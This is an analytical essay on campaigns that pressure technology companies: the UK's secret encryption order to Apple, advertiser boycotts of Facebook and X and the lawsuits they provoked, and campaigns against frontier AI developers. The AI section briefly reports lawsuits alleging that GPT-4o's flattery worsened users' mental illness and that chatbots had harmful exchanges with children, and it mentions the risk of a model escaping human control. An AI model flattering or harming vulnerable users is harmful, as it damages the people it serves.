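Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the UK government can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025 it gave Apple a notice targeting Advanced Data Protection, a setting that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. When the setting is on, Apple cannot hand over readable files, even in response to a lawful request.

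Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. It said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would, as The Record reported. That statement is compatible with the withdrawal, because Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption in Britain rather than adding a secret way into it. Apple therefore keeps the keys to British customers' files and can open them when the law requires. The notice is still secret, but Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting.

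Civil-liberties groups then campaigned against the secrecy. Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears certain national-security cases, and the government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The BBC, nine other media organisations and the British campaign groups Big Brother Watch, Liberty and Privacy International objected. Five members of the US Congress from both parties also objected, according to the tribunal. On 7 April 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's request. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals also brought a claim that the law behind such notices is unlawful, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

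American politicians applied much of the pressure. Computer Weekly describes fears in Washington that the order would expose Americans' data. President Trump compared the order to something you hear about China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review.

Public comments by US politicians and anonymous British officials also unintentionally helped persuade the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to confirm that Apple had received a notice. The judges confirmed it on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), reasoning that this would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't find elsewhere.

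After almost two years, campaigners have won openness about the notice but not the return of the encryption. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the question in the first half of 2027. Apple made a second complaint in the summer of 2026 (Liberty, 2026). Users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection in late November (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

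The government's case is stronger than its secrecy made it look. It argues that a judge can authorise police to search a suspect's home, parcel or car, so a phone company should not be able to put someone's files beyond any warrant. It also argues that elected governments should make such decisions, not technology companies' boards. The second point is a serious one for anybody who celebrates Apple's choices, since Apple alone decided both to build the scanning system and to drop it.

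However, a house search affects one suspect, while the notice removed a protection from every British customer. The argument from democracy was also hard to reconcile with the government's refusal to admit to Parliament that the notice existed.

The order supports critics' prediction in the 2021 dispute that governments would demand access. It also shows that cancelling the scanning did not protect Apple from such demands. If Apple had built the scanning system, the government could have asked for a wider list as well as an end to the encryption.

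### When both sides have supporters

A company in this position provokes one side whenever it concedes to the other, so in Baron and Diermeier's terms it has to compare two harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that Apple's managers expected a privacy campaign to cost $30 million if they scanned photos and a child-protection campaign to cost $20 million if they didn't. They would choose not to scan. But if survivors also had a 10 per cent chance of winning $300 million in damages over the refusal, the expected cost of not scanning would rise to $50 million, and the managers would switch. Whether either movement can add a legal penalty to its campaign matters more than how large each movement is.

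Child-protection groups can seek such penalties more easily than privacy groups, because a survivor can show a court a specific injury, whereas someone whose photos a government might one day search has not lost anything yet. Privacy groups do better in court when they challenge a government order, as in the British case. Governments also want access to encrypted data for their own investigations, so child-protection groups often have a powerful ally with the same immediate demand. But they may end up defending government powers that reach far beyond protecting children.

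When no law compels a company's decision, the outcome seems to depend on the company's reputation and what it has already built. Apple had marketed itself on privacy and in 2021 had not yet turned on its photo scanning, so it could drop the plan without taking anything away from users. Zoom found a compromise that addressed each side's main concern. Apple had fewer options because its design was already an attempt at compromise, and the remaining disagreement was over whether to check the photos at all.

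Companies are probably also less likely to remove an encryption feature that many people use. Messenger's encryption is on by default, so removing it would affect every user. Instagram's had to be switched on, and Meta could justify dropping it by pointing out that few people had done so. Zoom's free users won optional encryption in 2020, and the company could one day use the same argument to remove it.

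## Did advertiser boycotts change what social media platforms allow?

Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) make most of their money from advertising. It made up 85 per cent of Facebook's revenue in 2013, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook removes ads from pages with offensive content*. People who use a platform for free can't threaten to stop paying for it, so campaigners who want it to change its content moderation (its rules on what people may post and how it enforces them) have often pressed its advertisers.

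Campaigners may target advertisers because one large advertiser brings a platform far more revenue than one user. In 2019, Facebook had about 2.5 billion monthly users and took $69.7 billion from advertisers, or roughly $28 per user. Losing a million users would have cut that revenue by about 0.04 per cent. DW's *Will the Facebook advertising boycott work?* cites research that the 100 largest advertisers supplied about 6 per cent, an average of about $42 million each. Losing one of them permanently would have cost Facebook about as much as losing 1.5 million users. But the other 94 per cent came from millions of smaller businesses, many of which had no famous brand to protect and no better way to find customers.

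### Posts celebrating violence against women, 2013

In autumn 2012, feminist activists began asking Facebook to remove pages with titles such as "Raping Your Girlfriend". Lee's *WAM versus Facebook* recounts that six months of talks failed. International Business Times reported that Facebook's standard answer was that much of the material was tasteless humour rather than hate speech.

On 21 May 2013 the activists changed tactics and targeted Facebook's advertisers. Women, Action and the Media (WAM), a small American group, published *An Open Letter to Facebook* (2013) with Laura Bates of the Everyday Sexism Project, the writer Soraya Chemaly and about 40 organisations. They demanded that Facebook treat speech that glorified or trivialised violence against women as hate speech, train its moderators to remove it, and teach them how harassment affects women and men differently. They also asked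 users to contact companies whose advertisements appeared beside such posts and urge them to withdraw their advertising until Facebook acted. Activists sent the companies screenshots.

The letter also weakened Facebook's free-speech defence. Facebook already removed racist and antisemitic posts, and even photographs of breastfeeding, so it was willing to judge what people posted.

Facebook conceded a week later. Its vice-president for public policy, Marne Levine, wrote that "we need to do better – and we will". The company promised to revise its guidelines, retrain the staff who applied them, hold people who wrote cruel posts more accountable, and keep talking to women's groups, according to The World (2016). These promises closely matched the demands.

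Facebook said it had already been working on its systems for "several months", according to Daily Maverick's *Facebook says needs to improve response to hate speech*. That may be true, but activists had been complaining privately for about as long without getting a public commitment, so the advertiser campaign very probably explains why Facebook made the promises that week. The campaign can't have worked by hurting revenue, because only a dozen or so companies left and none was among Facebook's 30 biggest advertisers. Bad publicity did more than lost sales, as King found for boycotts generally.

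A month later Facebook stopped showing advertisements on pages with violent or sexual content. This solved the advertisers' problem without deleting any pages, which suggests that advertisers may be satisfied well before campaigners are. It also made the campaign harder to repeat, because activists could no longer take screenshots of famous brands' advertisements next to jokes about rape.

The rule lasted. Facebook's (2018) slides on its hate-speech policy give the example of instructions in Bengali for beating one's wife, and class them as violent speech directed at women, which moderators should remove. The slides don't show how reliably moderators did so, and early enforcement was clumsy. Just after making its promises, Facebook briefly locked out an Australian campaigner who had tried to post an example of the offending content.

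### Sleeping Giants and the screenshot

In November 2016 two American copywriters, Matt Rivitz and Nandini Jammi, began using an anonymous Twitter account called Sleeping Giants to ask followers to take screenshots of advertisements on Breitbart News, a right-wing website, and show them publicly to the advertisers. Many companies did not know they were paying for the site, because automated systems bought their advertising space. By February 2017 Sleeping Giants counted 820 companies that had withdrawn their advertising.

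Here ordinary supporters did something that a small staff could not, because different readers see different advertisements and it takes many people to find most of a site's advertisers. The request was also easy to grant. A company that blocked Breitbart lost one site among thousands and could reach the same readers elsewhere, whereas leaving Facebook meant giving up an audience that no other company except perhaps Google could match.

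### Stop Hate for Profit, July 2020

The largest advertiser boycott began three weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Facebook had refused to remove a post about the protests in which President Trump wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". On 17 June 2020 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, joined the NAACP, Color of Change, Common Sense Media, Free Press and Sleeping Giants in asking companies to buy no advertising on Facebook or Instagram in July. The coalition had mass memberships through groups such as the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation with local branches across the United States, and Color of Change, an online network for racial justice. But the boycotters were companies, which could join by issuing a press release.

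By 8 July more than 1,000 brands had paused their advertising, including Ford, Hershey and Levi's, according to Michigan Public (2020). Unilever, Verizon and Coca-Cola also stopped. The timing made this easier, because many companies had already cut their marketing budgets during the pandemic and wanted to be seen doing something about racism after Floyd's murder.

The lost revenue was small. Facebook's 100 largest advertisers provided 6 per cent of its $69.7 billion in advertising revenue in 2019, or about $350 million a month. If all of them had left for the whole of July 2020, Facebook would have lost about 0.5 per cent of a year's advertising revenue, and DW reports that most of them stayed. *Facebook ad boycott* (Abril, 2020) quotes an analyst who pointed to Facebook's 8 million advertisers and said, "It's not going to do anything to the company, financially." Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's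 chief executive, made the same point to explain why the company would not change its policies under threat. Facebook's advertising revenue rose 21 per cent in 2020, to $84.2 billion.

Facebook's shares fell 8.3 per cent on 26 June, the day Unilever joined the boycott, cutting the company's market value by about $56 billion. That is about 160 times the most its 100 largest advertisers could have withheld in July. The American market fell by about 2.4 per cent the same day, so the boycott can explain at most 6 percentage points of the drop, and the shares recovered within about a week.

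Facebook's managers did pay attention, though. Rashad Robinson, the president of Color of Change, told Marketplace (2020) that companies had described "frantic messages and phone calls" from Facebook's leaders. Robinson had an interest in saying so, but an advertising agency executive similarly told Digiday that every meeting with Facebook was about the boycott.

### Ten demands and a year of changes

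The Stop Hate for Profit website lists the coalition's ten demands. For those specific enough to check, the table shows what Facebook had done by the summer of 2021.

| Demand | What Facebook did | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a top-level executive with civil-rights expertise | Announced a civil-rights post in July 2020 and hired Roy Austin as a vice-president in January 2021, below the rank requested | Practice, in part |
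| Submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Agreed to an audit of its safeguards for advertisers and to an outside check of its enforcement figures | Policy |
| Refund advertisers whose advertisements ran beside posts it later removed | Announced no such scheme | None |
| Remove groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, violent conspiracies, Holocaust denial, and false claims about vaccines and climate | Removed a network from the Boogaloo movement, then QAnon groups, Holocaust denial and many false vaccine claims, but not climate denial | Practice, in part |
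| Make "common-sense" changes to stem radicalisation | The demand is too vague to check | Unclear |
| Stop recommending groups linked to hate or conspiracies | Stopped recommending political groups, permanently from January 2021 | Practice, in part |
| Automatically flag hateful posts in private groups for human review | Already scanned private groups before the boycott | No clear change |
| End special treatment for politicians | Promised in June 2020 to label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, and a year later stopped presuming that politicians' posts were newsworthy, but still exempted them from fact-checking | Policy, in part |
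| Set up expert teams to review reports of identity-based hate | Made no clear promise | None |
| Let victims of severe harassment reach a live employee | Made no clear promise | None |

The coalition met Zuckerberg on 7 July and was disappointed because Facebook offered neither detailed plans nor dates. Most of the changes Facebook did make concerned what people could post. It conceded little on refunds or help for victims, both of which would have been continuing expenses.

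Digiday noted that advertisers and the boycott's organisers wanted somewhat different things. Advertisers cared most about what appeared next to their own advertisements. The audit of advertising safeguards, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit listed among Facebook's measures, addressed that concern. In September Facebook, YouTube and Twitter also agreed common definitions of harmful content with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a body set up by the World Federation of Advertisers. This agreement probably mattered more to large advertisers than most of the organisers' ten demands, and it later became a legal liability for them.

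### How much was the boycott's doing?

The organisers claimed credit for the civil-rights job at Facebook, and the NAACP says on its website that it "directly happened because of our demands". The job was also connected with a civil-rights audit of Facebook, which had produced its first report in 2018, according to Fortune (2020). The auditors wanted a permanent civil-rights structure with an executive who took part in decisions about removing posts, so Facebook might have created the job without a boycott. But Robinson told Marketplace that Facebook added it in the final hours of the audit, when the boycott was a week old. Most likely, the audit supplied the idea and the boycott hurried the decision. Facebook had agreed to the audit under pressure from civil-rights groups, including Color of Change, so campaigners influenced the decision through both the audit and the boycott.

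The boycott is only one possible cause of the bans on particular groups. Facebook removed the Boogaloo network on 30 June, just after federal prosecutors linked the movement to a man accused of murdering two officers in California. It widened its action against QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers, as the November election approached. The murder case and the election each gave Facebook enough reason to act without a boycott.

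Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial is the strongest evidence that the campaign changed policy. In 2018 Zuckerberg had used Holocaust denial as an example of false speech that Facebook would leave up. He banned it in October 2020, saying that evidence of rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind. The ADL had been making this unusual and specific demand for about a decade, and Holocaust survivors had spent that summer publicly asking Zuckerberg for the same thing. The July boycott was part of this longer effort, and probably neither the boycott nor the survivors' appeals would have been enough alone.

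Facebook's suspension of Trump in January 2021 had little to do with the boycott. It came the day after his supporters stormed the Capitol, and Twitter, which had not been the campaign's target, banned him a day later. The riot was also why Facebook stopped recommending political groups permanently, after pausing those recommendations for the election.

The boycott probably affected the timing of several changes and the content of a few, but it did not satisfy its organisers. A year later, Color of Change was still collecting signatures urging Facebook to carry out the audit's recommendations (Color Of Change's *Tell Facebook to enact the full set of recommendations*).

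### New owner, new rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within weeks restored Trump's account, offered an amnesty to most other suspended users and stopped enforcing the rule against false claims about Covid. Many large advertisers left. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. After he endorsed an antisemitic post that November, another group of big companies paused their spending, and he told them on stage, with an obscenity, to go away.

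As a share of revenue, the loss was about a hundred times larger than in July 2020, and it lasted much longer, but X still didn't bring back the old rules. The advertisers had no single agreed demand, which made it harder for X to win them back with one concession. But the main reason X held out was probably Musk himself. He owned the company with a few partners, had no public shareholders to answer to, and had bought it partly to loosen its rules. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, conceding would have meant giving up something he valued more than the revenue.

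Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed course in January 2025 without a change of owner. It replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender, for example by dropping its ban on describing women as household objects or property. It kept its bans on Holocaust denial and on threats of violence against women, so it did not undo everything the campaigns of 2013 and 2020 had won. Fact-checking had not been a concession to either boycott, as Facebook introduced it in 2016.

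Meta made the announcement less than two weeks before Trump, who had once threatened Zuckerberg with prison, returned to office. Politics is the obvious explanation. A moderation policy is easy to withdraw because it consists only of a company's rules and its instructions to staff. Facebook had tightened its rules in 2020 under pressure from civil-rights groups and brands, and loosened them under pressure from a government that could regulate and sue it. No comparable boycott followed in 2025, when advertisers had a new reason to be careful.

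### Lawsuits against the advertisers

In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. The federation closed GARM within days, saying that the alliance had limited resources. Long before any judge had considered its claims, X had therefore got rid of the body that had negotiated common standards with the platforms.

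On 26 March 2026, Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed X's lawsuit accusing advertisers of an illegal boycott (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She wrote that X had "not stated an antitrust injury" (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). Antitrust law protects competition, so a company that sues under it must show harm from reduced competition, and losing customers is not enough. Boyle had also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, but because it did not belong in a Texas court (JURIST, *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*).

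X kept some of its leverage even after losing in court. In July 2026 it settled with the federation, and their joint statement said the agreement "resets the relationship" (TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, 2026). X is still pursuing ten advertisers, and told the appeals court that they had taken part in "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). The US Justice Department backed X in August (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others reply that X lost their business to competitors after Musk took over (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

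The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, got further by going after the agencies that buy advertising for brands. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts before Trump appointed him (D.C. Circuit, 2025). On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018. The FTC alleged that the agencies had used GARM and another trade body to set a common "brand safety floor", a minimum standard a website had to meet before they would place advertisements on it. Sites they judged to carry misinformation fell below it.

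All three agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. Their rivals Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in 2025 as a condition of merging, and Havas agreed to one in June 2026. When it announced the Havas settlement, the FTC said all of the "Big Six" agencies were under orders. The orders bar them from agreeing on common brand-safety standards or restricting advertising on politically motivated grounds.

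The FTC had less success against the groups that supply campaigners with evidence. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media-monitoring organisation, reported that major brands' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued it in Texas, and X's subsidiaries sued in Ireland and Singapore. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, and in May 2025 the FTC demanded a long list of internal documents. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that federal courts blocked both states' investigations and then the FTC's demand, which the judge in the FTC case called "a straightforward First Amendment violation".

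In April 2026 the FTC withdrew that demand, along with similar ones to NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, and the Global Disinformation Index (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). Media Matters won at nearly every stage of the legal fight over the investigations. But it laid off staff in 2024 while fighting them, and a larger group with a steady income from members would have paid the legal bills more easily. NewsGuard has also challenged the FTC in court, where appeal judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the advertising-agency merger settlement did to the company (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

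### Collusion, censorship or free speech?

Conservative critics object to advertiser boycotts on two grounds. The first is that boycotts amount to censorship, because a site that a few large advertisers reject may be unable to pay its writers, whatever its readers think of it. The second is that boycotts are collusion, because companies that should compete are agreeing whom to do business with. Ferguson combined the two objections in 2024. When the investor Marc Andreessen complained about the boycott of X, Ferguson replied that a "concerted refusal to deal can violate the antitrust laws" (quoted in Reason, 2026, a free-market magazine critical of his investigations).

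The FTC has made a more careful collusion argument than X. In its April announcement, it argued that the victims included advertisers. It said agencies should compete by offering each client the brand-safety rules that suit it best, and that a shared minimum standard removed that choice. Boyle's ruling doesn't resolve this argument because it concerned X's losses, not advertisers'. No court has tested the argument at trial because every agency settled.

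Defenders of boycotts reply that nobody has a right to someone else's advertising budget, and that asking a company to stop spending money is ordinary political speech. American law supports much of this. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, and that campaigners did not owe the merchants for business lost because of it. But in 1990 the court denied that protection to a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees, because they were competitors seeking better pay for themselves.

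On that distinction, Stop Hate for Profit looks lawful. Its organisers did not compete with Facebook or each other, they asked in public, and they wanted a change in policy, not money. The objection is stronger against the agencies. They were competitors that together bought much of the country's advertising, so a site they wrongly labelled as misinformation would have had few other sources of advertising. That kind of power is a reasonable concern whichever side it favours.

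The censorship objection can also apply to the FTC's remedy. The FTC's orders forbid agencies to restrict advertising for some political reasons, which means a government body decides which of a buyer's reasons are acceptable. Its demands to Media Matters targeted the people who had published the evidence. Advertiser pressure isn't confined to one side of politics. Supporters of Gamergate, an online movement hostile to feminist critics of video games, used it against Gawker Media in 2014, and Breitbart responded to Sleeping Giants by calling for a boycott of Kellogg's.

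Even weak lawsuits can deter advertisers, because an advertiser has little at stake in someone else's campaign. For example, a brand that would lose $300,000 in profit by leaving a platform for a month, but expects to gain $500,000 of goodwill, would join a boycott. If it also saw a one-in-twenty chance of spending $10 million on a lawsuit, its expected cost would rise by $500,000 to $800,000, and it would stay out. Other companies can make this calculation even if X loses its appeal.

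Advertisers can still leave X or Facebook one at a time for their own reasons, and Boyle's ruling makes that safer. Stop Hate for Profit relied on hundreds of companies visibly leaving in the same month at the same request, and that tactic has become riskier.

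## What have campaigns against frontier AI developers won so far?

Campaigns against frontier AI developers have helped to change some products, some protections for children and the legal structure of one company. No campaign has yet demonstrably made a developer test a model more thoroughly, secure it better, or delay or withhold its release. Campaigners have mostly tried to influence developers through customers, courts, regulators and investors. An advertiser boycott like the one against Facebook would have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, which earn most of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on their models.

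### Who campaigns

Groups that work only on the dangers of advanced AI are mostly small. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Its volunteers hold protests in several countries, usually with dozens of people at each. ControlAI, based in London, asks supporters to write to their legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules.

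The organisations with large memberships work on many issues besides AI. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, claims about 500,000 members and supporters. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members, and SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and broadcasters, has about 160,000. Ekō can email its millions of supporters about AI, but it also emails them about other issues, such as pipelines.

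About 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a statement on keeping people in charge of AI. They included both unions, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Ekō, PauseAI, ControlAI and Public Citizen. The signatories ranged politically from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, to Progressive Democrats of America. Christian groups also signed, as did parents' groups such as Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, which had campaigned for Apple to scan iCloud for images of child abuse.

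Only about nine of the 40 organisations on the list have a mass membership or belong to a body that does. Their endorsement doesn't show that the members care much about AI, since a union's officers can sign a declaration without asking them. The list is better evidence of how many kinds of organisation now consider AI relevant to their work. Such a broad coalition can agree on a principle more easily than on a demand that a particular company could meet.

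### Results by kind

The table sorts the main campaigns by what they affected, as of early December 2026.

| Kind of change | Campaign | What the company did | Level reached | The campaign's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | Users demanded the return of GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI restored it to paying users, then retired it six months later | Practice, since reversed | Almost all |
| Military use | Boycott of ChatGPT, 2026 | OpenAI added a limit on surveillance to a Pentagon contract | Policy | Some, along with staff and press criticism |
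| Protection of minors | Parents' lawsuits and reports, 2024–2025 | OpenAI added parental controls, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats | Practice | Large, along with regulators |
| Corporate structure | Coalition against OpenAI's conversion, 2024–2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control | Practice, in part | Large, but only through two attorneys general |
| Disclosure | PauseAI's protest over Google DeepMind's late safety report, 2025 | Google published a safety report with its next flagship model | Practice | Probably small, because new rules required it |
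| Testing, security and holding back models | Lawsuit, petition and public statement, November 2026 | Nothing so far | None | None |

### Users who wanted a model back

The quickest win came from ChatGPT users acting without an organisation. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose warm manner many people had grown attached to. Many users complained online, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

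This change passes all three attribution tests. It followed the demand and matched it exactly, and nobody has suggested another reason for it. It was also very cheap for OpenAI, which still had the model and only had to keep running it.

The concession lasted only until February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to save it, without success. By then several families were suing OpenAI, alleging that the model's flattery had worsened their relatives' mental illness. Some users were therefore asking OpenAI to keep a model that others considered dangerous, much as Apple had faced opposing campaigns over encryption. Customer pressure can make a developer less cautious as easily as more cautious.

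The boycott of ChatGPT was more political. QuitGPT, which began early in 2026, asked people to cancel their subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump. It grew suddenly at the end of February, when OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

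QuitGPT soon claimed 1.5 million participants, and US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. In early March the company added wording barring intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The financial threat was modest. If all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had left, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month, or about 1.5 per cent of its revenue at the time. Many can't have been subscribers, because the count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign. Damage to OpenAI's reputation probably mattered more, as it usually does in boycotts.

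The boycott's share of the credit is also uncertain. QuitGPT wanted people to leave ChatGPT and had not asked for new contract wording. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and their position was closer to what OpenAI conceded on surveillance. QuitGPT has since turned towards elections. Its form *No AI money in politics* asks politicians to refuse donations from Leading the Future, a fund set up by AI executives and investors, and makes no demand of the developers.

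### Parents and chatbots

Parents have won more lasting changes. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In September 2025 two campaign groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversations between the company's chatbots and researchers posing as children. On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats within a month.

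Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for shutting out teenagers. The day before, two American senators had introduced a bill to keep minors away from such chatbots. The parents' lawsuits and evidence had helped to produce the news reports, the regulators' interest and the bill, so the campaign was very probably one of the original causes, even though the threat itself was legal. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, but it was popular with teenagers, so it had at least as much to lose from shutting them out as OpenAI would, and this was a large concession by the standards of these campaigns.

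OpenAI moved faster. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT before he killed himself. They asked the court to order parental controls, among other things. A week later OpenAI said it would introduce such controls within a month, and it did so on 29 September. Parents can now link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

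OpenAI's action matched this specific demand, which is good evidence that the case had an effect. OpenAI had another reason to act, because the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in the same weeks. The company may also have planned some controls before the Raines sued, but the speed of the announcement is hard to explain without the lawsuit.

The effect on teenagers' safety is harder to establish. The parental controls do nothing for a child whose parents never link the accounts, and a teenager can unlink them, although the parents then get a notice. Measuring the effect would require OpenAI to publish how many families use the controls and how often the alerts are correct.

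Both cases depended on a few bereaved parents and their lawyers. Membership organisations contributed tests of the chatbots and kept raising the subject with legislators. The harm was also easy to understand and had already happened, neither of which is true of the risk that a future model escapes human control.

### OpenAI's corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into an independent business and leaving the nonprofit with shares but no control. Critics said this would abandon the nonprofit's legal duty to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

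Public Citizen had been urging California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's status since early 2024. A coalition of California charities and foundations, which grew to more than 60 organisations, added to the pressure. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, lawyers and scientists published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. It asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan.

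On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26 per cent of the new company and could appoint its board. The attorneys general also obtained commitments that the nonprofit's safety committee would keep its authority over releases.

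Pressure from the attorneys general was almost certainly decisive, because they could have taken OpenAI to court. But the campaigners had told them which legal duty was at stake, given them former employees' evidence and made it embarrassing for them to do nothing. Researchers played a similar part when they documented Sandvine's work in Egypt before the US government acted. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now a competitor, was also suing to block the conversion, which gave OpenAI another reason to compromise.

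Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's control would be weak in practice. The objection has some force, since the two boards had mostly the same members. Even so, this campaign came closest to affecting whether a model is released. The safety committee could already delay launches, and the settlement made that power harder for the company to remove, though it did not say when the committee must use it.

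### Publishing safety tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their most powerful models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

About 60 people joined PauseAI's protest against the delay outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, where they staged a mock trial of the company. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter, which asked Google to set firm dates for publishing safety reports, to treat a model as released once the public could use it, and to name the outside bodies that had tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside experts, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.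 It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

Google published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model launched in November 2025, a change in practice that met part of PauseAI's demand. But Google had by then signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety report by the time a model goes on the market, and California had passed a law with a similar requirement. Either would explain the change without PauseAI's campaign. The parliamentarians' support may have made Google more careful, but there is no direct evidence of this.

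PauseAI showed that a small group can win political support by pointing to a specific broken promise. Sixty legislators repeating that complaint are harder to ignore than 60 protesters outside an office.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog with a handful of staff, campaigns on broken promises more systematically, by tracking which developers have published the safety policies they agreed to write. In May 2025 it pointed out that Musk's company xAI had missed its own deadline, and xAI published a policy that August. The tracking may have led xAI to publish sooner, but the company had already promised the policy.

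In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety policy required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI decides what that wording means unless a regulator or judge steps in.

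OpenAI also sent the Midas Project and other critics legal demands for documents in 2025, as part of its dispute with Musk. Such demands can be costly for small staff-run groups, as they were for Media Matters when X and several officials pursued it.

### The lawsuit against five developers

The most ambitious demand so far came on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case.

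The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices but not to award them damages. They allege that the developers endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, and the development of superintelligence among the practices that the complaint calls unlawful.

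Anyone suing under this law must have lost money or property. The four groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms the models could cause. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverting resources can meet this requirement if an organisation spent them on its ordinary mission and not simply to create a lawsuit. A group that campaigned on AI before the case may find it hard to separate the two kinds of spending.

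Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The companies can hardly deny making these statements, but a warning about AI's future does not prove that a company is breaking the law today.

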